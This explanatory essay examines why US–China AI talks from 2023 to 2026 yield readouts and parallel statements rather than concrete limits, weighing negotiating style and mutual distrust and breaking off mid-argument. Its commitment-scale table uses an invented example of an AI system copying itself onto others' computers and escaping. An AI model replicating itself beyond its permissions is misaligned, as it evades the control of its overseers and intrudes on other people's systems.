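# Why US–China AI dialogues end in joint statements rather than concrete measures

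## What the two governments have discussed and what each meeting produced

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on artificial intelligence (AI), and their officials held the first talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Their presidents have discussed AI several times since, and in September 2026 the two governments set up a regular AI dialogue. The two countries have the world's largest AI companies and markets, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and they compete hard in the field. The talks are supposed to keep that competition from causing an accident. US officials in 2024 spoke of "responsibly managing competition". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the new dialogue, said on November 10, 2026 that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according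 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The agenda has become more specific. Before Geneva, the White House said only that the two sides would discuss how each understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI systems. In late 2024, the two presidents discussed AI and nuclear weapons. By autumn 2026, the two sides had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release.

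The common complaint that these talks end in joint statements rather than concrete measures has some merit. But people use "joint statement" loosely for several kinds of outcome, some of which commit a government to much less than others.

### A scale of commitment

The scale below runs from the weakest commitment to the strongest. The examples are invented and all concern the same danger, an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers.

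| Kind of outcome | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | One government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed | Washington reports that its delegation raised the danger of self-copying systems. Beijing's summary leaves the subject out. |
| Parallel statements | Separate texts in which each government reports the same point in similar words | Washington and Beijing each report that both sides recognize the danger. |
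| Joint statement | A single text that both governments issue together | Both publish one sentence: the two sides will work to prevent AI systems from copying themselves without permission. |
| Procedural measure | A commitment about communication, such as a hotline or a duty to notify, which limits no capability | Each government promises to telephone a named office in the other capital within 24 hours of learning that such a system has escaped. |
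| Substantive limit | A commitment that restricts what a side may build, train or deploy | Neither government lets a company release a model that copied itself in testing. |

Procedural measures and substantive limits are both concrete measures because they specify an action and who will take it, so people can later check whether it was done. For example, a telephone log would show whether a promised call was made within 24 hours, but nobody could establish five years later whether the two sides had really "worked to prevent" something.

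A joint statement takes more agreement than parallel statements, even when the words are nearly the same, because the two governments have to settle on a single text. After the Washington summit of September 2026, they published separate announcements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost clause for clause in describing a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn and a channel for incidents. But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't mention that agreement. The dates also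 differ slightly, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. These differences matter little for a dialogue, but a difference over what counts as "super intelligence" could matter a great deal in a rule about which models a company may release.

The scale does combine who stands behind the words with what the words require. Two governments can announce a hotline, which is a procedural measure, in parallel statements without ever signing a common text, and they can also sign a common text that requires almost nothing. On November 19, 2026, Trump, President Xi Jinping and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a three-way peace declaration in Shenzhen, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). It is clearly a joint statement. It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date,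 and it does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. It therefore makes sense to record the form of each outcome separately from its place on the scale, and to place each outcome by its strongest commitment.

### The exchanges from 2023 to 2026

Two of the entries below need caveats. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks to the May 2026 summit in Beijing and the September summit together, not to the May summit alone. Sources also differ on which meeting was the "first" AI dialogue. China-US Focus uses the term for Geneva, the first meeting between the two governments devoted to AI. China's Ministry of Commerce uses it for the talks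 of September 20–23, 2026, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during the two countries' regular trade consultations. The ministry is evidently counting from the start of the new arrangement.

| Date and place | Who met | Form of the outcome on AI | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–2, 2023, Bletchley Park, England | Representatives of 28 countries, including the US and China, and of the European Union | One declaration in all their names | Joint statement |
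| November 15, 2023, Woodside, California | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi | Separate texts reporting a plan for government talks on AI | Procedural measure (the promise to meet), in parallel statements |
| March 21, 2024, UN General Assembly | All member states | A US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China as a co-sponsor | Equivalent to a joint statement |
| May 14, 2024, Geneva | Officials of both governments | Separate accounts of an exchange of views | Readouts |
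| July 1, 2024, UN General Assembly | All member states | A Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity, with the US as a co-sponsor | Equivalent to a joint statement |
| November 16, 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Separate texts affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Parallel statements |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Better communication on AI risks, in Ng's combined list for May and September | Procedural measure at most |
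| September 20–23, 2026, New York and Washington | Bessent and He | Separate accounts of the talks | Readouts |
| September 24, 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Separate, closely matching texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | Procedural measure, in parallel statements |
| November 19, 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | A remark by Xi in the Chinese account | Readout |

The Bletchley declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted. Its signatories recognized that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to work together on the problem, but the declaration left each country to decide what to do. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House later said that both leaders had noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and to improve AI safety. The practical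 result was a promise of talks between the two governments. This was a very small procedural measure, but it could be verified, and the two governments held the talks in Geneva six months later.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. The American resolution dealt mainly with making AI safe and trustworthy and using it for development. The Chinese resolution was about helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI at all. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, but resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so co-sponsoring one did not oblige either government to change anything at home.

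However, the two governments do not value the forum equally. Beijing wants the UN to play a larger part in setting rules for AI, according to China-US Focus, partly to keep American companies and officials from setting them on their own and partly to win over developing countries that have no leading AI firms. Washington had put more of its effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Both governments are also selective about which agreeable-sounding statements they sign. By June 2024, more than 50 governments had backed a US-written declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had declined to.

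The incident channel, a direct line for warning of serious AI incidents, determines where the Washington summit of September 2026 sits on the scale. That placing is slightly generous because the channel is still only a plan for a procedural measure. Nearly two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not name who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. However, both governments have promised to build it, and it will be possible to tell whether they have.

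The Shenzhen meeting is the hardest entry to classify, but "readout" is the safer label because accounts of what the leaders agreed differ. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. An unsigned summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the leaders agreed to set up guardrails for AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese account, because Beijing had every reason to publicize American agreement to something Xi had just asked for. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition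 that day to global rules that could constrain AI, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

American and Chinese academics, former officials and company researchers also hold unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues, where they clarify terms, discuss case studies and simulate crises. The participants speak for themselves and have no authority to negotiate, so anything they agree on is only advice to their governments.

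### Which meetings produced a joint statement

The only shared texts on AI in the record, the Bletchley declaration and the two General Assembly resolutions, came from large gatherings, so the complaint that US–China dialogues end in joint statements is wrong about the form. Woodside, Lima and the Washington summit produced parallel statements. Geneva, the trade talks of September 2026 and Shenzhen produced only readouts. Ng's summary of Beijing in May 2026 does not show which form the AI result took.

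Woodside produced a promise to meet, and the Washington summit produced a dialogue and a channel, so "no concrete measures" is also a little too harsh. But neither government has agreed with the other to limit what it builds, trains or deploys. Diplomats and scholars have offered five explanations for this.

1. The two delegations negotiate in different ways, with American officials wanting to start from small, specific measures and Chinese officials wanting to settle the general principles of the relationship first.
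2. Neither government trusts the other, so each suspects that a proposal is a way of gaining an advantage.
3. The two countries have unequal chips, models and weapons, so the same limit would cost one of them more than the other.
4. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping to a limit on AI.
5. Leaders gain more at home from announcing talks than from accepting limits on their own companies and armed forces.

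## The view that the two delegations negotiate in different ways

American and Chinese officials may fail to agree on concrete measures because they want to tackle issues in opposite orders. Tong Zhao, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put this most clearly in *How to Engage China* (The Diplomat, 2011), years before the AI talks began. Zhao had watched unofficial exchanges on nuclear weapons between the two countries and argued that they deal with distrust in "fundamentally different ways". Americans start with small, specific problems and hope that success there will make the large ones easier. The Chinese believe the two governments must recognize each other as partners before they can cooperate effectively on anything specific. A quarrel over Taiwan or the South China Sea therefore gives Beijing a reason to put off the specific business too.

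Americans who have discussed military AI with Chinese experts have also noticed this difference. A former senior US official says in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that the Chinese approach to almost any subject is to "figure out some big picture principles", and that the Americans had to move the talks "from principles to practice".

The two sides again described their talks differently in 2026. Bessent said after the May summit that the new talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The official Chinese announcement did not say what the talks would cover, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken only of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. According to Global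 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce introduced its account of the September trade consultations, which also covered AI, with the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation".

The view fits the American side less well. Before the Geneva talks, a US official said they would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that both countries had set low expectations. Experienced Americans don't all prefer specifics, either. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, argued at a Washington event in October 2026 that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control, as China Daily's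 *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported. American officials usually want to settle specifics first once they are ready to settle something, but they don't seek them at every meeting.

### Where the two habits come from

The American habit comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed a series of narrow agreements while remaining enemies. In 1972, they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, still call arms control a "proven" way to manage military risks, including those with China. A writer in Asia Times suggests that the United States and China start by warning each other before missile launches, as Washington and Moscow did for decades, and then build a better crisis channel.

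*Chinese Negotiating Behavior* traces step by step how Mao Zedong, Zhou Enlai, Deng Xiaoping and others handled talks with the United States. Richard Solomon wrote the original study in 1985 to prepare senior American officials for such talks. In the Council on Geostrategy's *Negotiating with Chinese*, Charles Parton, a British diplomat who spent 22 years working in or on China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, writes that Chinese officials often announce "principles" in advance and refuse to discuss details until the other side accepts them.

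### Why a general sentence survives

A difference in order could explain why talks go slowly. It could also explain why they tend to end in a general sentence rather than in nothing. Suppose that a first round has three items on the table:

- a hotline for emergencies, which the Americans want first and the Chinese want last;
- a pledge of mutual respect, which the Chinese want first and the Americans want last;
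- a sentence saying that humans should control certain weapons, which either side would accept at any time.

The Americans first propose the hotline. It is cheap, and they think a few years of answered calls would give both governments some reason to trust each other. The Chinese reply that it is too early for a hotline, because two governments that haven't agreed on how to treat each other have nothing useful to say on one. They propose the pledge instead. The Americans reply that it is too early for the pledge, because respect should follow from a record of kept promises. They may also worry that Beijing would cite the pledge whenever Washington sold arms to Taiwan.

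Neither delegation has rejected the other's item, but each has moved it to the end of the agenda, where it thinks the item belongs. They can agree on the sentence about human control because it is general enough for Beijing to treat as a principle and names a danger definite enough for Washington to treat as a first step. Both delegations want something to show for the trip, so they announce that sentence. The next round begins with the same two agendas and ends with the same result. Both governments might eventually be willing to sign all three items, but they would still leave with only the one that requires no concessions.

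American officials call hotlines "guardrails" that keep a dispute from escalating, according to Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer*. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, responded in 2023 that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", China Daily reported. An article in China-US Focus makes the broader Chinese case that Washington concentrates on managing a crisis after it has begun, while Beijing wants Washington not to provoke one.

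The third item also has real counterparts, beginning with the Biden–Xi statements on nuclear weapons of November 2024. Two years later, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That was one American official's account, so it is no stronger evidence than a readout, but it is the kind of statement one would expect if the sequencing argument is right.

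This argument has a gap, because if the order were the only obstacle, the two delegations could sign the hotline and the pledge on the same day. The Washington summit of September 2026 looks a little like such a package, since the two presidents agreed on the incident channel during a state visit by Xi, which is a very public mark of respect. Experienced diplomats surely know how to trade one item for another, so when they don't, one side probably dislikes the item itself and not just the order.

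### Style as culture, as routine and as tactic

People who say that the Chinese negotiate differently may mean any of three things, and Parton suggests all of them within a few pages.

Some people who hold this view attribute the difference to culture. Nancy Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, describes a group of American and Chinese arms control experts who met to discuss why the two countries disagree about openness. The group observed that in Chinese culture, people's obligations depend more on the general nature of a relationship than on the details of a contract. If so, Chinese officials would care less about the number and location of American weapons than about whether the United States regards China as an adversary or a partner. They would therefore find a declaration of peaceful intent informative, even though an American official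 might consider it empty.

Others who hold this view point to bureaucratic routine. According to Parton, Chinese negotiators usually carry a brief fixed by senior leaders and have very little leeway to depart from it. The brief may contain few ideas for putting anything into practice. Such an official can restate principles but cannot bargain over how a hotline would work. The choice of lead ministry also matters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led at Geneva, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, and its job is to manage the relationship with the United States rather than the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, argued at the October event for beginning with limited, "piecemeal" sharing of information about incidents, but thought that even this needed a "green light from the top in China".

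The American system also has routines that cause problems, but they differ from China's. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* lists competition between government departments among America's weaknesses in a crisis, and highly centralized decision-making among China's.

The remaining possibility is that negotiators use principles as a tactic. A delegation that gets its principles accepted has narrowed the talks before they start. It can also offer to drop a principle later in return for a concrete concession. Parton says that Chinese negotiators do both, and that near the end of a negotiation they "happily abandon" principles they had called unshakable.

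These claims have different consequences, so evidence could in principle tell them apart.

| If the habit is | It should appear among | It should change with |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Chinese participants of every kind, official or not, on every subject | Very little, and slowly |
| Routine | Officials of any highly centralized government who carry a fixed brief | The ministry in charge, or how much its officials may decide |
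| Tactic | Chinese officials, when delay or a general pledge suits Beijing | What Beijing stands to gain |

Of the explanations for this difference, culture has the least support in the available evidence. Yu (2022), in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*, points out that Soviet leaders also wanted to agree on strategic principles at the top before turning to practical matters, so the habit is unlikely to be peculiarly Chinese. Yu, a professor at Peking University, accepts that China approaches the United States this way, and traces the resemblance to centralized decision-making in both China and the Soviet Union.

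The Soviet case also shows that a principles-first government can sign concrete measures. In 1967 the United States proposed talks on naval incidents, but Moscow did not offer to open them until the spring of 1971, when relations were improving. The negotiations then went quickly, and the two sides signed an agreement in May 1972. The Soviet delegation included several of the navy's most senior officers, so it may have had more freedom than usual. In 1987 the two governments agreed to a substantive limit, the elimination of a whole class of nuclear missiles, after the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had overruled opponents at home.

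The unofficial talks on military AI are also evidence against the cultural explanation. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop recalled an exercise in which a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a lot of work on safety. The official said this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", and the group then discussed how to test such weapons and investigate accidents.

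Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, said that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. But if a role-playing exercise and some written definitions could shift the Chinese participants towards details, their original preference can't have been very strong. These participants also had no official brief, which is consistent with the routine explanation. The evidence is limited because it comes from Americans describing their own success, and because Chinese experts who attend such meetings may be unusually willing to discuss details.

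Routine and tactic are harder to tell apart. A negotiator who suddenly drops a supposedly unshakable principle may have been bluffing, or may have just received new instructions. The best evidence would be the instructions themselves. Holding out for a pledge would suggest a tactic if the instructions allowed the delegation to discuss a hotline, and routine if they didn't mention hotlines. Outsiders rarely see such instructions. Solomon's study remains valuable because it could draw on the official record of the negotiations, but it covers that record only up to 1984.

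### Whether style explains anything by itself

The main objection is that negotiating style may only reflect the delegations' interests. On this account, Chinese officials ask for principles first because they don't want the specific measure on offer, and delaying is more polite than refusing.

Hotlines are the critics' best example. Michael Green, a former official on the US National Security Council, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Beijing doesn't want to make it easier for the United States to continue activities such as flying patrols over the South China Sea. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," Green says. If hotlines make patrols safer and China wants the patrols to stop, China has a good reason to avoid hotlines whatever its negotiating style.

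The history of the military hotline fits this fairly well. American defense officials proposed one in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed on it in February 2008, according to the military affairs website War on the Rocks. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to use the hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who recounted the episode in 2026, thinks a hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way. A defender of the style view might say that the balloon had damaged the relationship, so by principles-first logic the time for phone calls had passed. That is possible, so the refusal is consistent with both explanations.

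Chinese negotiators can also be specific when they want something. At Geneva, according to China-US Focus, they pressed the United States to reverse its tightening limits on technology sales. During the nuclear test ban negotiations of the 1990s, China accepted that the treaty needed both remote monitoring and on-site inspections, and argued over how they should work. Gallagher reports that its objections generally reflected a worry that countries with advanced intelligence services would have an advantage. A weaker power has good reason to prefer general promises of restraint that also bind the stronger side, because detailed disclosure would leave it exposed. If China became clearly stronger, its preference for general principles might well fade.

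The objection can apply to both governments. Kimmel notes that each may have reasons to "want to talk but do nothing", such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules. A disagreement about the order of business is convenient for such a government because it can avoid admitting that it does not want a deal.

The best argument for this view is that differences in negotiating style can do damage even when the two countries' interests overlap. Gallagher argues that each country has an internally consistent but different way of thinking about security, and that this difference can add to mistrust even when officials on both sides want to cooperate. For example, an American official takes a demand for mutual respect as stalling, while a Chinese official takes a request for a hotline as a sign that the United States plans to keep doing dangerous things. Both may be wrong, in which case each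 misunderstands what the other wants.

The unofficial talks give this reply some support. The Chinese participants became more willing to discuss details during the role-playing exercise, although China's interests had not changed. But they were not making decisions for their government, so the exercise shows that negotiating style can obstruct a conversation but doesn't show whether it has ever obstructed a deal.

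I think it would be a mistake, then, to treat style and interests as rivals in every case.

The reply supports only a fairly small claim, that different negotiating styles could delay or even spoil a deal both governments want. They would not explain why a government turns down a deal it dislikes.

### What the view predicts

If negotiating style is the obstacle, changing the negotiators should change the outcome, but the kind of change that matters depends on where the style comes from. If it is a cultural habit, replacing a few individuals would do little. If it comes from routine, a different lead ministry or a delegation with more authority should get more concrete results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a similar change, with both governments sending senior officials and technical experts together. It attributes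 the Geneva talks' drift into political and trade disputes to a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. If the focus on principles is a tactic, new negotiators should make no difference until Beijing wants something different. The change of negotiators in 2026, when Bessent and He took over the subject, is a rough test of these explanations.

If negotiating style explains the poor results, they should also be poor on every other subject, because the delegations would bring the same habits to all of them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. People involved in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about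 nearly every topic. The former officials' low ratings are consistent with the style view, but the sample is tiny, Kimmel chose it from professional contacts, and every topic concerned AI.

A better test of this view is what the two governments have done on other subjects. The Chinese ministry's September 2026 statement opened with mutual respect but also listed reciprocal tariff cuts and a new trade council among the matters discussed, so stating principles evidently doesn't keep Chinese officials from discussing specifics. If the two governments have also signed and carried out concrete measures on other subjects with the same negotiating habits, those habits alone can't explain the lack of limits on AI.

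## The view that neither government trusts the other

Distrust could stop a deal that both governments want. Washington and Beijing might each be glad to limit a dangerous kind of AI model if the other did the same, yet each could refuse to sign because it expects the other to cheat. Negotiating style would then matter little, since changing the agenda wouldn't make either government more likely to keep its word.

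Mutual suspicion was already plain after the Geneva talks. The White House said its officials had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). Beijing said its officials had protested American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024).

### Why Beijing suspects the safety talks

Chinese suspicion centers on export controls, the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Washington defends them on security grounds, while Chinese officials say the real aim is to hold back China's technology industry. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, said after the Geneva talks that Washington tends to "weaponize AI" to keep its own advantage, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive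 exchanges on AI* (2024). The newspaper noted that Reuters had just reported American plans to put "guardrails" around the most advanced AI models to keep them from China. American officials also use that word for crisis hotlines, so Chinese diplomats might well have been unsure which meaning was intended.

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic called on Washington to coordinate a slowdown in AI development with China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American debate "fear-mongering", and people in China saw the proposal as another attempt to preserve the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). They had some grounds for this view, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay calling for the slowdown that "a Chinese lead in AI would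 pose grave danger" (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

Amodei does not speak for the US government, and Trump rejected the slowdown too. But people in Beijing may not separate American companies from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

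Safety talks also give each side information about the other. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that Washington would learn something about China's advances and vulnerabilities from the renewed dialogue, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That is a sensible argument to make to skeptical Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less in the talks.

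Distrust may not fully explain Beijing's dislike of a slowdown. Channing Lee of SCSP, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the Chinese leadership worries mostly about losing control of information and social order, and that it wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly. If so, Beijing might have refused to slow down even if it had fully trusted Washington. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He recommended tighter governance and more home-grown technology but did not call for a slowdown.

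### Why Washington doubts Beijing

American officials complain mostly about conduct. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation "groundless". Twelve days later, Bessent and He met in New York and discussed AI safety. The accusation matters for any future limit because Beijing would have to enforce that limit on these same companies, and Washington had just said that Beijing probably knew what they were doing.

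China's record on crisis lines gives Americans another reason for doubt. The Chinese military did not connect a US call during the 2023 balloon crisis. Lim and Kok recall that US officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. These unanswered calls give little reason to expect that Beijing would promptly call to report an AI accident of its own, even if they aren't quite broken promises.

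### The chip rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licenses for the most advanced chips, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up elsewhere, especially China.

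The rule also restricts remote access, in which a company rents time on advanced chips in a foreign data center instead of buying them. Accounts differ on which data centers this covers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a restriction on data centers in countries under American arms embargoes. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centers anywhere in the world will need a license to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The broader account fits better with the rule's stated purpose, quoted by CyberScoop, of undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. With that wording, the US government concedes part of what Beijing alleges, since it refers to companies in general and not only to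 those that supply the Chinese military.

Beijing responded the next day. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat was believable because in August China had answered restrictions from two other US agencies by tightening exports of drone parts to the United States, among other steps, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

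The timing may have had more to do with American politics than with the summit. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under pressure after reports that the department had ignored chip smuggling to China, and Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings. But Chinese officials can't see American motives, and the Treasury's role must have looked bad to them. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

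The presidents met despite this distrust, and Bessent afterwards announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The two governments can evidently agree on a general statement without trusting each other, though distrust could still keep them from accepting a concrete limit.

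### How much trust a limit requires

Game theorists have a simple model of this problem, the assurance game. Each player prefers cooperating to exploiting the other, but only if the other cooperates too. Suppose each government must decide whether to keep a deal. The table gives the value of each result to one government, first for a limit on dangerous models and then for a general statement. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

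| Result for one government | Limit | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the deal | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither side keeps it | 2 | 2 |
| This government alone breaks it | 3 | 2.1 |
| This government keeps it and the other cheats | 0 | 1.9 |

Let *p* be the probability, in this government's view, that the other side will comply. Keeping the limit is worth 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 4*p* on average. Breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Keeping the limit is therefore worthwhile only if

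4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

If each government thinks the other is 60 percent likely to comply, each expects a payoff of 2.4 from keeping the limit and 2.6 from breaking it. Neither will sign, even though each would prefer that both keep the limit.

For the statement, the condition is

2.5*p* + 1.9(1 − *p*) ≥ 2.1*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 1/5.

A government can sign the statement even if it thinks the other side will probably ignore it, because being cheated leaves it only 0.1 worse off than having no deal. Making a limit smaller does not by itself have the same effect, because the threshold depends on the ratio between what a government loses by being cheated and what it gains from a deal both sides keep. If every number in the limit column were a tenth as large, the threshold would still be two-thirds.

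The game also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint. If breaking the limit alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would break it even if it fully trusted the other to keep it. Beijing more or less suspects Washington of having this preference. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). If Washington would rather be ahead than share a limit, Beijing's suspicion is accurate, and the obstacle is a conflict of interest rather than distrust.

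### How a government could earn trust

Some scholars, known as offensive realists, think governments can never be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that governments can reassure each other by sending costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to imitate.

In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and each sees what the other did the first time before choosing again. A hostile player gives up more by cooperating than a well-meaning one, because it would have profited from exploiting the other. If the stakes of the first meeting are very low, a hostile player will cooperate anyway and wait for a bigger gain. If they are very high, even a well-meaning player won't take the risk. Only well-meaning players cooperate in a range between these extremes, so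 cooperating there proves that a player is well-meaning. Kydd concluded that such a range exists however little the players trust each other at the start.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Players knew whether they themselves were well-meaning and the odds that their partner was. At the lowest first-round stakes, well-meaning players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player meant well. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent. Costly signals worked, but initial trust mattered much more than Kydd had predicted. When the chance of a well-meaning partner was only one in three, pairs of well-meaning players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students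 playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, but the experimenters had chosen conditions that favored cooperation, so governments could easily do worse.

On this view, hotlines and general statements are unlikely to build much trust. They are easy to agree on because neither government risks much, and for the same reason they reveal little about either's intentions. The two governments could announce them for years without either learning whether the other would comply with a limit.

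CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes several ways a government can back up its signals about AI. It can stake its reputation on a public promise, spend heavily up front on facilities for testing models, or accept a continuing burden such as accounting for the chips in its data centers.

Washington could also aim its export controls more narrowly. The November rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times. A wider exemption for civilian uses would interfere much more with the aims of a government that wanted to hold back all Chinese AI than with those of one that worried mainly about weapons and hacking. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

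Beijing could punish a company for distillation, which would be harder to do if it had secretly encouraged the practice. It could also require AI companies to publish their safety tests. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe dangers but does not publish the results. Chinese officials could also respond on the new incident channel during a dispute, even when they would be tempted not to.

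Even a costly signal may be a poor guide to what a government will do later. Patell and Guest point out that a cost large enough to restrain the United States today might matter little if AI made it far more powerful. Leaders also leave office or change their minds. The November rule itself scrapped a Biden administration licensing rule, which reminded Beijing how quickly American policy can change.

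### Rivals who signed anyway

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet in 1972 they restricted missile defenses and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Distrust alone therefore does not rule out limits on weapons.

Defenders of the distrust view reply that each superpower could check compliance, largely by counting launchers from satellites. In the game, checking reduces the damage from being cheated. Suppose a government would discover cheating early enough to respond, so that being cheated is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Keeping the limit is then worthwhile if

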